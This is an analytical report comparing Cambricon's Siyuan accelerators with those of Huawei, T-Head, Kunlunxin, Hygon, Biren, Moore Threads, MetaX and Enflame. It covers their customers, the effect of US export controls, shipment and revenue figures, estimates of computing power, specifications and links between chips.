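# Cambricon compared with Huawei Ascend, Hygon, Biren and other Chinese AI chipmakers

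## The companies and their chips

Cambricon Technologies is a Beijing company that designs chips for training and running artificial intelligence models. Its Chinese competitors include Huawei, the chip arms of the internet groups Alibaba and Baidu, and the specialist processor firms Hygon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame. They all sell in China's AI chip market, which was dominated by Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, before US export controls cut into its sales. The research firm Bernstein still put Nvidia's share of that market at 66% in 2024, according to KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer*.

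These companies make AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. One type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia first developed for drawing images. Cambricon's and Huawei's chips are another type. They have no graphics functions, and their circuits are laid out around the operations that AI models repeat most often. Buyers use accelerators for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and for a large model it uses thousands of chips for weeks. Inference runs the finished model for users.

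### How an accelerator is made

Few companies in this business own a factory. Cambricon has been "fabless" since its founding, according to its annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告* (2026). It designs and sells chips and pays other firms to manufacture, package and test them. Its engineers send a finished layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry prints the circuit many times on a round slice of silicon called a wafer, which is then cut into pieces called dies. A finished chip may combine several dies.

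An accelerator can compute only as fast as data reaches it, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, right beside the processor. A packaging firm then mounts both on a shared base with very dense wiring. Packaging and testing made up about 12% of Cambricon's cost of sales in 2025.

A fabless company cannot easily change foundries, because every manufacturing process has its own design rules, and a move means redoing much of the layout and paying for new test runs. Cambricon has already had to move. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, made its Siyuan 290 chip of 2021. The later Siyuan 590 probably comes from SMIC, China's largest foundry, according to *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. SMIC makes it on its N+2 process, roughly equal to the 7-nanometre generation that TSMC offered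 years earlier. TrendForce lists Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX as users of the same process, so these companies compete for SMIC's wafers as well as for customers. Cambricon also depends heavily on a single supplier, not named in its accounts, which received 55% of its purchasing budget in 2025.

### Units of comparison

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. The multiplication puts different number formats on one scale, since a chip can typically do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. Huawei's Ascend 910B performs 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 320 × 16 = 5,120. In October 2023 the US set a TPP of 4,800 as the main threshold above which a data-centre chip needs a licence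 for export to China.

Analysts often add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI chip sales, divides a chip's peak rate by the H100's. TPP and H100-equivalents are both based on peak specifications, and neither accounts for memory, software or the links between chips.

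Those links matter because the largest models do not fit on one chip. A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by the fastest links so that they can work on one model together. Nvidia's most common Blackwell system has 72 GPUs in a rack. The average selling price is a product's revenue divided by the number of units sold, and analysts use it to estimate chip numbers from company accounts.

### Cambricon

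Cambricon came out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (2026) names the brothers Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi as its founders. The founding shareholders, however, were Chen Tianshi and Zhongke Suanyuan, an asset-management company of the academy's computing institute. They registered the firm on 15 March 2016 with capital of 900,000 yuan, according to the notes to Cambricon's 2024 accounts, *财务报表附注* (2025). Chen Tianshi, a former researcher at the institute, is chairman and general manager and held about 28% of the shares at the end of 2025.

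Cambricon began by licensing processor designs for phones. Huawei built them into its flagship phone chips of 2017 and 2018, and its fees supplied nearly all of Cambricon's revenue in those years. Huawei then developed its own architecture, Da Vinci, which it used in later phone chips and in its Ascend accelerators. Cambricon lost its main customer, which also became a competitor. Huawei made the switch in 2019, although Tom's Hardware places the loss just before early 2024. Cambricon says more than 100 million phones and other devices contain its designs, but licences and software brought in only 2.3 million of its 6,497 million yuan of revenue in 2025.

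Cambricon replaced the licences with its Siyuan line of data-centre accelerators. It listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, on 20 July 2020 and reported no annual profit until 2025. Its business has kept growing since, with revenue of 3.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Yicai's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). Epoch AI attributes essentially all of Cambricon's accelerator revenue since 2024 to one chip, the Siyuan 590. Cambricon says little about the chip. Its 2025 annual report lists the Siyuan 100, 270, 290 and 370 as its cloud products but omits the 590, so most public information about the 590 comes from analysts and the press.

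In 2024 Cambricon again depended on a single customer, which supplied 79.1% of its revenue. Most observers think that customer was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. As evidence, Epoch AI cites separate reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590 chips that year, roughly 80% of the number Epoch thinks Cambricon made.

Cambricon's top five customers still accounted for 88.7% of revenue in 2025, against 94.6% the year before, but revenue was spread far more evenly among them. The largest customer paid 1,703 million yuan, or 26% of revenue, and the other four accounted for about 22%, 19%, 12% and 10%. Cambricon describes the third-largest as a long-standing partner and the rest as new customers. Epoch AI concludes that the company has moved from one buyer with a steep discount to several who pay closer to market rates.

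That conclusion is plausible, but the accounts list the buyers of the chips, who may not be the users. Cambricon sells to server makers as well as to internet companies, so one internet company could be using chips bought by several of the five customers. If ByteDance was the big customer of 2024 and still buys directly, it would have to be the long-standing partner in third place, and its spending would have grown by only about a third in a year when Cambricon's revenue rose more than fivefold. It may instead have shifted its orders to intermediaries. Either way, ByteDance has remained important to Cambricon. *国产GPU的“信创替补”时代结束了* (智械岛, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the chipmakers' half-year results, describes Cambricon as one of ByteDance's core suppliers.

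### The rivals

Huawei has a wider reach than Cambricon's other rivals. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs the Ascend accelerators and processors for phones and telecoms equipment. Huawei builds complete servers and clusters around Ascend chips, runs them in its own cloud and sells them to outside customers.

Alibaba set up T-Head in 2018, and its cloud business is the natural buyer of T-Head's Zhenwu accelerators. Kunlunxin began as Baidu's chip department and became a separate company under Baidu's control in 2021. Baidu is its main customer. Kunlunxin plans to launch five chips by 2030.

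In 2016 the American chipmaker AMD licensed its processor designs to joint ventures with Hygon. Hygon has since sold central processors compatible with x86, the standard used by most of the world's servers. According to Laoyaoba, a Chinese electronics news site, telecoms, finance, internet and education customers use these processors on a large scale. Hygon also sells accelerators it calls deep computing units (DCUs), which resemble GPUs in design. Because its total revenue includes central processors, it is a poor measure of Hygon's AI business. The server maker Sugon, Hygon's largest shareholder, builds machines around its chips.

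The Chinese press calls the remaining four companies, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame, the "four little dragons" of GPUs, although Enflame, like Cambricon, makes chips designed specifically for AI rather than GPUs. Biren, founded in Shanghai in 2019, makes GPUs for computing only. Moore Threads has the broadest product range of the four. Zhang Jianzhong, a former Nvidia vice president, founded it in Beijing in 2020 to build GPUs that handle graphics as well as AI. *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (Cao, 2026) reports that Moore Threads attributes much of its recent growth to sales of complete AI clusters. 智械岛 finds that the company still lacks a large core customer. MetaX was also founded in 2020, in Shanghai, and is led by AMD veteran Chen Weiliang. In March 2026, TrendForce described both Moore Threads and MetaX as still seeking breakthrough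 orders.

Two AMD veterans founded Enflame in Shanghai in 2018. The company depends heavily on Tencent, the owner of WeChat, which is a shareholder and the source of 74.9% of its revenue. In August 2026, Enflame was still planning its stock market debut, with a target of US$893 million (Li, 2026, *China GPU race, Part 2*).

The table sets the companies side by side. The Ascend, Zhenwu, Kunlunxin and Hygon product lines follow TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026).

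| Company | Owner or listing | Type of design | Data-centre chips | In-house or anchor buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Shanghai, July 2020 | AI-only processor | Siyuan 590 | ByteDance (according to press and analysts) |
| Huawei (Ascend) | Private, owned by employees | AI-only processor | Ascend 950 series | Huawei's own cloud |
| T-Head | Alibaba | Parallel processor for AI | Zhenwu series | Alibaba |
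| Kunlunxin | Baidu | AI-only processor | P800, M series | Baidu |
| Hygon | Shanghai, August 2022 | GPU-like accelerator, beside x86 processors | DCU series | Sugon, as server maker |
| Biren | Hong Kong, January 2026 | GPU for computing only | BR106, BR166 | None known |
| Moore Threads | Shanghai, December 2025; plans Hong Kong listing | GPU for graphics and AI | MTT S5000 | None known |
| MetaX | Shanghai, December 2025; plans Hong Kong listing | GPU | Xiyun C series | None known |
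| Enflame | Planned Shanghai listing | AI-only processor | S60, L600 | Tencent |

The last column shows the most important commercial difference among these firms. Huawei, T-Head and Kunlunxin each belong to a group that needs accelerators for its own data centres. They can count on a first customer, and they can adapt chip and software to each other before outsiders see the product. Selling to others is harder for them, since an internet company may hesitate to depend on a competitor's chip division. Cambricon belongs to no such group and can in principle sell to all of them, but it has to compete for each order.

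Many Chinese chipmakers got their start from a state-backed programme to replace foreign technology in government and state-owned firms. 智械岛 regards that market as small and full of custom projects, and puts internet companies at 53% of Chinese spending on accelerator cards in 2025. Internet companies test a chip for two years or more before placing a large order. 智械岛 considers Cambricon the only independent firm to have completed the move from the state market to internet companies. The next may be Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller GPU company outside the group compared here. Analysts quoted in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) consider it the best placed of the second-tier suppliers to gain from ByteDance's spending, and Reuters has reported talks between the two companies over 50,000 chips.

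Large buyers can also become competitors, as Huawei did. TrendForce wrote in August 2026 that China's AI infrastructure is moving towards a mix of domestic GPUs and chips that companies design for their own use.

### How US export controls reach these firms

US export controls helped create the market these companies now sell in. When the US restricted Nvidia's best chips in late 2022, Nvidia designed weaker versions for China, the A800 and H800. The US banned those in October 2023. Nvidia followed with the much slower H20 in February 2024, and the US halted its export in April 2025. Epoch AI thinks the halt probably sped up demand for Cambricon's Siyuan 590. The US partly loosened its policy in December 2025, when President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 with a 25% fee to the US government, and Beijing began to consider limits on imports.

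The US also restricts the Chinese firms directly through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which nobody may supply US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The department added Huawei in May 2019, Hygon in June 2019, Cambricon in December 2022, and Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023. Those rounds did not include T-Head, Kunlunxin, MetaX or Enflame. Cambricon confirms in its annual report that it and some of its subsidiaries are on the list, and warns investors that this puts its supply chain at risk. Because of its listing, Hygon received no newer processor designs from AMD.

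US export controls have hurt these companies most by cutting off foreign manufacturing. In 2020 the US extended its controls to overseas factories that use American equipment, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Huawei still obtained TSMC-made dies for Ascend chips through an intermediary until 2024, and it also relied on imported HBM. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron made nearly all of the world's HBM when the US restricted its export to China in December 2024. Chinese designers have since had to rely on stockpiles, a young domestic memory industry and SMIC, which has been on the Entity List since December 2020.

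## Market share by units, revenue and computing power

Cambricon's size relative to its rivals depends on whether one counts chips, money or computing power. It ranks third among Chinese suppliers by chips shipped, behind Huawei and T-Head. It has less revenue than Hygon but more profit. In 2025 it sold about a seventh as many accelerators as Huawei, but they provided only about a twentieth as much computing power in total.

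### Units shipped

The most widely quoted shipment counts come from the market research firm IDC, and most press accounts of them rely on Reuters, which has seen IDC's reports. Suppliers shipped about 4 million accelerator cards (circuit boards that carry an accelerator) in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million, AMD about 160,000 and Chinese companies 1.65 million, roughly half of which came from Huawei. Cambricon and Kunlunxin tied for third place among Chinese suppliers with about 116,000 cards each, or 7% of Chinese companies' shipments and just under 3% of the whole market.

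Nvidia's shipments fell to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Cambricon had 5% of the market and moved ahead of Kunlunxin.

| Supplier | Cards shipped, 2025 | Share of market, 2025 | Cards shipped, first half of 2026 | Share of market, first half of 2026 |
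|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7% | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 90,000–100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3% | 70,000–90,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 80,000 | 2% | 50,000–70,000 | 3% |
| MetaX | about 65,000 | 2% | no separate figure | – |
| Moore Threads | no separate figure | – | 50,000 or more | – |

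The ranges combine two sets of published figures. Eastmoney's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026) puts Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads at between 50,000 and 100,000 cards each, and IDC's rounded market shares narrow the range for the first three. Cambricon's rounded 5% share of about 2 million cards means it shipped at least 90,000, which is more than one and a half times its average pace in 2025. Huawei's pace rose by about 40%, and T-Head's did not rise.

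Biren and Enflame have no separate figures in either period. Subtracting the cards shipped by Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX from the 2025 total for Chinese cards leaves about 140,000. Biren, Enflame, Moore Threads and all the smaller suppliers combined therefore shipped only slightly more than Cambricon alone.

Nvidia's 34% share is the least certain figure. IDC did not specify which products it covers, or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300, according to ifeng's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026). Nvidia cannot legally sell those chips in China. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that Nvidia's share in China was hard to measure, but that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia on the figures Huawei could count. An error in Nvidia's figure would change Cambricon's share of the whole market but not its position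 among Chinese suppliers.

That position is uncertain because the published figures do not quite add up. IDC counted 1.016 million non-GPU accelerators in the first half, when they outnumbered GPUs for the first time. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) attributes 95% of them, or about 965,000, to Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon. Yet the four companies' figures add up to 895,000 at most. The missing 70,000 cards are nearly as many as Kunlunxin shipped in the half-year, so the ranking below T-Head is less certain than it appears in the table.

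Unit counts also don't reflect differences in computing power. Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's Ascend 910B each count as one card, although the H20's TPP of 2,368 is less than half the 910B's.

### Revenue and profit

Company accounts are more reliable than market counts, since companies must publish them, but they cover everything a company sells, not just AI chips. The table gives the latest results for four listed companies, in billions of yuan.

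| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Net profit | Other products in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | January–September | 9.53 | +107% | 3.71 | Almost none |
| Hygon | January–September | 14.96 | +58% | 2.85 | x86 central processors |
| MetaX | January–September (company forecast) | 2.54–3.11 | +106% to +151% | 0.59–0.72 | Not broken down |
| Moore Threads | January–June | 1.74 | +147% | Loss, 96% smaller | Graphics products, complete clusters |

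Cambricon's revenue is the easiest to interpret because data-centre products brought in 99.98% of it in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce. Its profit also comes almost entirely from its business. Cambricon's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), its third-quarter report, puts nine-month profit at 3.52 billion yuan, excluding subsidies, investment gains and other items that may not recur. Operations brought in only 228 million yuan of cash over the same nine months, as the company spent heavily on inventory and advance payments to suppliers.

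Hygon's revenue was more than 50% higher than Cambricon's, but its profit was lower, according to China Securities Journal's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026). Hygon's net profit was 19% of its revenue, compared with 39% for Cambricon. Hygon also sells x86 processors, so these figures are of little use for comparing the two firms' AI businesses. On 27 October 2026, Cambricon's market value was 574 billion yuan and Hygon's was 435 billion, according to Ge's *China AI Chip Stocks Slide Despite Surging Earnings* (2026). Both companies' shares had fallen more than 40% from their highs around July.

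MetaX expects a profit for the first nine months after a loss of 346 million yuan a year earlier, but chip sales probably do not explain most of the improvement. It lost 98.8 million yuan in the first quarter on revenue of 562 million (Peddie, 2026, *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*). Zheng (2026) calculates in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* that the company's forecast implies a third-quarter result between a loss of 25 million and a profit of 105 million yuan. That leaves a profit of about 710 million for the second quarter, on revenue of only about 760 million. Chipmakers do not normally keep more than 90% of their revenue as profit, so a one-off gain is the likely explanation.

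Moore Threads earned more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). It was still making a small loss. Cambricon's revenue for the same six months was 6.0 billion yuan, about three and a half times Moore Threads' revenue. Biren and Enflame are harder to compare because Biren's Hong Kong listing requires it to report only twice a year, and Enflame was still preparing its listing in August.

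Company accounts are less useful for Huawei, T-Head and Kunlunxin because much of their output stays within the parent group. When Alibaba's cloud business buys a T-Head chip, Alibaba can set the price itself, and the payment cancels out in its consolidated accounts. Huawei also sells many Ascend chips in complete systems, whose price includes networking and storage.

The few public figures are rough. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in March 2026 that T-Head's annualised revenue was on the order of 10 billion yuan, according to Huxiu's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026). That would put T-Head close to Cambricon, whose first-half revenue was equivalent to 12 billion yuan a year. Baidu is preparing to list Kunlunxin separately and is seeking a valuation of about US$50 billion. A listing would require Kunlunxin to publish its own regular accounts.

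### From Cambricon's revenue to its chips

Cambricon does not publish sales of the Siyuan 590, but Epoch AI has estimated them from Cambricon's 2025 annual report. The report lists 127,673 chips and boards produced and 117,436 sold. The sales figure includes both Siyuan 590s and edge chips, which are small, very cheap processors that run AI models inside devices.

To separate the two, Epoch AI first works back to 2024. Cambricon reported that production grew by 409.84% in 2025 and unit sales by 201.57%, which means it produced about 25,042 units in 2024 and sold about 38,943. Epoch AI treats all the units produced in 2024 as Siyuan 590s, since other analysts had estimated shipments of 25,000 to 26,000 that year. It assigns the other 13,901 units sold to edge chips. Edge products brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan per chip. At the same price, edge revenue of 3.39 million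 yuan in 2025 corresponds to about 7,204 chips. The rest is subtraction and division:

- Siyuan 590s sold in 2025: 117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232
- Average selling price: 6.48 billion yuan of data-centre revenue ÷ 110,232 = about 58,760 yuan

The 2024 split between Siyuan 590s and edge chips is the weakest step in Epoch AI's estimate. If every unit produced that year was a Siyuan 590, the edge chips sold must have come from older stock, but Epoch AI offers no direct evidence of this. An error here would have little effect, because even if Cambricon had sold no edge chips in 2025, the number of Siyuan 590s would rise by only 7%. IDC's count of about 116,000 is also close to that estimate.

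The price is less certain than the quantity. Cambricon's data-centre revenue includes some complete servers, so part of Epoch AI's average of 58,760 yuan per chip may have paid for other components. But press reports from September 2025 put the chip's market price higher, at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Large customers may have received discounts, which would explain the difference.

The estimate also shows that revenue can grow faster than output. Data-centre revenue rose about 5.6-fold in 2025, while unit sales of the Siyuan 590 rose about 4.4-fold. The difference arose because the average price increased by 26%.

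Cambricon earned an average of about 60,000 to 66,000 yuan per card in the first half of 2026, based on its data-centre revenue and IDC's range of 90,000 to 100,000 cards. This is only slightly more than in 2025, which suggests that the Siyuan 590 still made up nearly all of its sales. The 590's successor, the Siyuan 690, costs about 135,000 yuan, according to *Inside Cambricon’s AI workload Test* (Liao, 2026). If the 590's price did not change, the 690 accounted for at most about a tenth of the cards shipped.

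Cambricon's rivals seem to earn less per card. Moore Threads shipped at least 50,000 accelerators in the same six months, so even if they brought in all its revenue, it earned at most about 35,000 yuan on each. Dividing half of Wu's annualised figure for T-Head by 133,000 cards gives about 38,000 yuan per card. These firms may sell weaker chips or charge less for similar ones, and T-Head's result also depends on the prices Alibaba pays internally.

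Hygon's accelerator revenue can only be estimated from the number of units sold. At Cambricon's average price, those units would have brought in roughly a third to a half of Hygon's 9.1 billion yuan of first-half revenue. On that assumption, Cambricon has the larger AI business, despite its lower total revenue.

### Computing power

Epoch AI counts each Siyuan 590 as 0.26 of an H100, based on the chip's reported peak of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The 110,232 chips sold in 2025 therefore equal about 29,000 H100s.

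Epoch AI combines several analysts' estimates to put Huawei's 2025 volume at about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips and 600,000 of the newer 910C. The 910B chips contribute about 70,000 H100-equivalents and the 910C chips about 460,000, for a total of 530,000 with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000.

| 2025 | Cambricon | Huawei | Cambricon as a share of Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators sold | 110,000 | 800,000 | 14% |
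| H100-equivalents | 29,000 | 530,000 | 5% |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator | 0.26 | 0.66 | 39% |

The gap widens because three quarters of Huawei's accelerators were 910Cs, each with about three times the peak speed of a Siyuan 590. Cambricon sold no comparable chip in volume that year.

The gap between Huawei and Cambricon in computing power depends mainly on how many of Huawei's cards were 910Cs, which is disputed. IDC's count of 812,000 cards supports Epoch AI's total of 800,000 but does not separate out the 910Cs. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 653,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI largely follows that estimate because SemiAnalysis's work is the most detailed. Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each of the two models. With Bernstein's numbers, Huawei's total would fall to about 390,000 H100-equivalents, and Cambricon would have about 7% as much.

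The US Commerce Department gave a far lower total of 200,000 Ascend chips. If all of them were 910Cs, Huawei would still have sold about five times as much computing power as Cambricon. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China, leaving out those with dies from TSMC.

Published specifications for the Siyuan 590 also conflict. A 16-bit figure that Epoch AI reports but does not use would raise Cambricon's total by about a third, again to around 7% of Huawei's.

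Epoch AI has no such totals for the other Chinese companies, so Cambricon's overall rank by computing power is unknown. T-Head is probably ahead, because it shipped 265,000 cards in 2025 by IDC's count. It would have matched Cambricon even if its chips were on average only 11% as fast as an H100, which is less than half the speed of a Siyuan 590. Kunlunxin shipped as many cards as Cambricon, so their order depends on whose chips were faster.

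Cambricon and Huawei were both small by international standards. Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it tracks, most of them American, sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide in 2025. Huawei accounted for about 5% of that total and Cambricon for about 0.3%.

A year's sales also differ from the computing power available to AI developers. A chip may spend months in a warehouse or an unfinished data centre after the supplier records the sale, and Cambricon sells partly through server makers, so some of its chips pass through another company before reaching users. Older chips also stay in service. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's data-centre chips at three to six years, so many that Chinese companies bought before 2026 are probably still running. Nvidia's share of the computing power in use in China may therefore be well above its 34% share of new shipments.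 Cambricon's may be lower than its share of recent shipments, because it has made nearly all of its sales since 2024.

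## Chip performance on paper and in use

Cambricon's main product, the Siyuan 590, has a quarter to a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 and is roughly level with Huawei's older Ascend 910B. Its successor, the Siyuan 690, comes close to Huawei's newer chips on paper. Huawei is further ahead in joining chips into large systems. There is also stronger public evidence that Ascend chips work in practice, because developers have trained large models on them and published some of the results.

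### Specifications

The table gives each chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, with the number format in brackets, and its total processing performance (TPP). "Unknown" means there is no reliable public figure.

| Chip | Peak rate | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Process | Scale-up domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 512 (8-bit) or 345 (16-bit) | 4,096–5,520 | 80 GB HBM | Unknown | SMIC N+2 | Unknown |
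| Cambricon Siyuan 690 | Over 700 (16-bit) | Over 11,200 | 196 GB HBM | Unknown | SMIC N+2 | Unknown |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320 (16-bit) | 5,120 | 64 GB HBM | 1.6 TB/s | 7 nm class | 8 chips |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 (16-bit) | 12,800 | 128 GB HBM | 3.2 TB/s | 7 nm class, many dies from TSMC | 384 chips |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2,000 (4-bit) | 8,000 | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 1.6 TB/s | SMIC N+3 | Up to 8,192 chips |
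| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2,000 (4-bit) | 8,000 | 144 GB HBM | 4 TB/s | SMIC N+3 | Up to 8,192 chips |
| Hygon DCU, Biren BR166, Moore Threads MTT S5000, MetaX C600, Enflame L600 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 80 GB HBM | 3.35 TB/s | TSMC, 5 nm class | 8 chips |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 (16-bit) | 2,368 | 96 GB HBM | 4 TB/s | TSMC, 5 nm class | 8 chips |
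| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 54,000 | 288 GB HBM | 8 TB/s | TSMC, 5 nm class | 72 chips |

The Ascend 950 figures come from Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. *SMC-AI* (2026), a study of physics simulations on AI chips, gives the 910C's memory figures. The memory figures in the 910B row are assumed to be half the 910C's, because the 910C joins two similar dies.

The Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C. Huawei shrank each of the chip's two compute dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks it did so to get more working dies from SMIC's wafers. But the 950 can compute with 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers, while the 910C is limited to 16-bit numbers and 8-bit integers.

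The Siyuan 690's figures are less certain because Liao attributes them to market materials that Cambricon has not confirmed. Liao also reports a common performance target of 80–85% of an H100. A peak of 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second is only about 71% of the H100's, and the chip would need roughly 790 to 840 trillion to reach the target on peak speed alone.

Alibaba says T-Head's Zhenwu M890 performs 600 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has 144 GB of HBM, according to Wccftech. That speed would give it a total processing performance (TPP) of 9,600. But Alibaba also says the chip is three times as fast as Nvidia's H20, which would be only about 444 trillion operations per second. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) puts Kunlunxin's P800 at 345 trillion, which makes it comparable to Huawei's 910B.

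*China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that MetaX began mass production of its C600 in May 2026, using an entirely domestic manufacturing process. Hygon presented new data-centre GPUs in June. Neither announcement is enough to tell how these chips compare with Cambricon's.

### How fast is the Siyuan 590?

Three published figures for the Siyuan 590 lead to different estimates of how much computing power Cambricon sold in 2025. The last column shows each chip's computing power as a fraction of an H100's, multiplied by the 110,232 chips that Epoch AI estimates Cambricon sold.

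| Reported figure | TPP | Share of an H100 | Cambricon's 2025 sales in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 trillion 8-bit operations | 4,096 | 26% | About 29,000 |
| Bernstein's TPP | 4,493 | 28% | About 31,000 |
| 345 trillion 16-bit operations | 5,520 | 35% | About 38,000 |

Epoch AI uses the lowest figure, partly because it fits press reports that the Siyuan 590 has about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The A100's 8-bit peak is 624 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI's figure of 512 trillion is 82% of that. But those reports may refer to speed in real use. Liao, for example, describes 80–90% of an A100 as the chip's "effective" performance. A chip with a higher peak but weaker software could perform the same in use.

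The highest figure appears on a slide attributed to Chen Yunji, Cambricon's co-founder. It also fits what is known of the Siyuan 690, which combines two dies on the same manufacturing process. Two dies at 345 trillion would give 690 trillion, close to the reported 700 trillion. Starting from 256 trillion, the 16-bit equivalent of the lowest figure, each die would have had to become 37% faster on the same process for the two to reach 700 trillion.

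Neither argument is conclusive. TrendForce estimates that the 590 was only 15–20% faster than the Siyuan 290, with the gain coming from better memory and more compute units.

### Memory bandwidth

A chip reaches its peak rate only if it has enough arithmetic to do for each byte it reads. The two stages of inference differ in this respect. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so it uses each parameter for many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and must reread the model's parameters, along with cached data from the conversation, at every step.

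Memory bandwidth therefore limits decode. A chip that has to read 40 GB for each step can take at most 40 steps a second at 1.6 TB/s, or 100 at 4 TB/s, however fast its arithmetic. Operators process many users' requests together so that the requests share each read of the parameters, but the chip still has to read each user's cached data separately.

Huawei designed the two versions of the Ascend 950 around the difference between prefill and decode. They share a compute die, but the 950PR has slower, more plentiful memory and is meant for prefill. The 950DT has HBM and is better suited to decode.

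By Bernstein's figures, the Siyuan 590 has almost twice the H20's TPP. But the H20 has more memory bandwidth than even an H100, and the 590's bandwidth is unknown, so the H20 could still be faster for decode.

### Links between chips

In a large training run, thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and exchange results at every step. If the links between them are slow, the chips sit idle. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. Communication took 52% of the time the chips spent running program routines.

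The institute used Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 central processors across 16 racks. Huawei describes the design in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Each server holds eight Ascend chips, and two layers of switches connect the 48 servers. The network is non-blocking, meaning all the chips can send data at full speed at once. By Huawei's own measurements, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within a server.

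With this system, Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its 384 chips have a combined TPP of about 4.9 million, compared with 3.9 million for a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s. They also have more than twice as much memory in total. But Huawei needs over five times as many chips and 16 times as many racks, and each chip's link carries 0.4 TB/s, compared with 0.9 TB/s for Nvidia's.

A domain this large is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their parameters among "experts" and send each token to only a few, because the experts can be spread over many chips. In the Shenzhen tests, sending tokens to experts and back took only 14.5% of communication time, which the institute credits to CloudMatrix's fast links.

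Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and connects up to 8,192 chips. The chips cannot all communicate with one another at full speed, because data between distant chips passes through several shared links. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows communication.

It is unclear what Cambricon offers at this scale. Liao puts the Siyuan 690's link bandwidth at more than 890 gigabits per second (about 0.11 TB/s), roughly a quarter of the 910C's in CloudMatrix. If the source meant gigabytes, the 690 would match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The number of Siyuan chips that can share a scale-up domain is also unknown, as it is for Hygon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) names T-Head and Huawei as companies competing on whole systems.

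A company without a large domain can still build a training cluster, but more of the traffic has to use the slower network between servers, so its engineers have to divide the model more carefully.

### Software

Most AI developers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls a ready-made routine, or operator, for each calculation. Nvidia has been building its operators and programming tools, known as CUDA, since 2006. Its competitors need their own operators, compilers, communication libraries and debugging tools.

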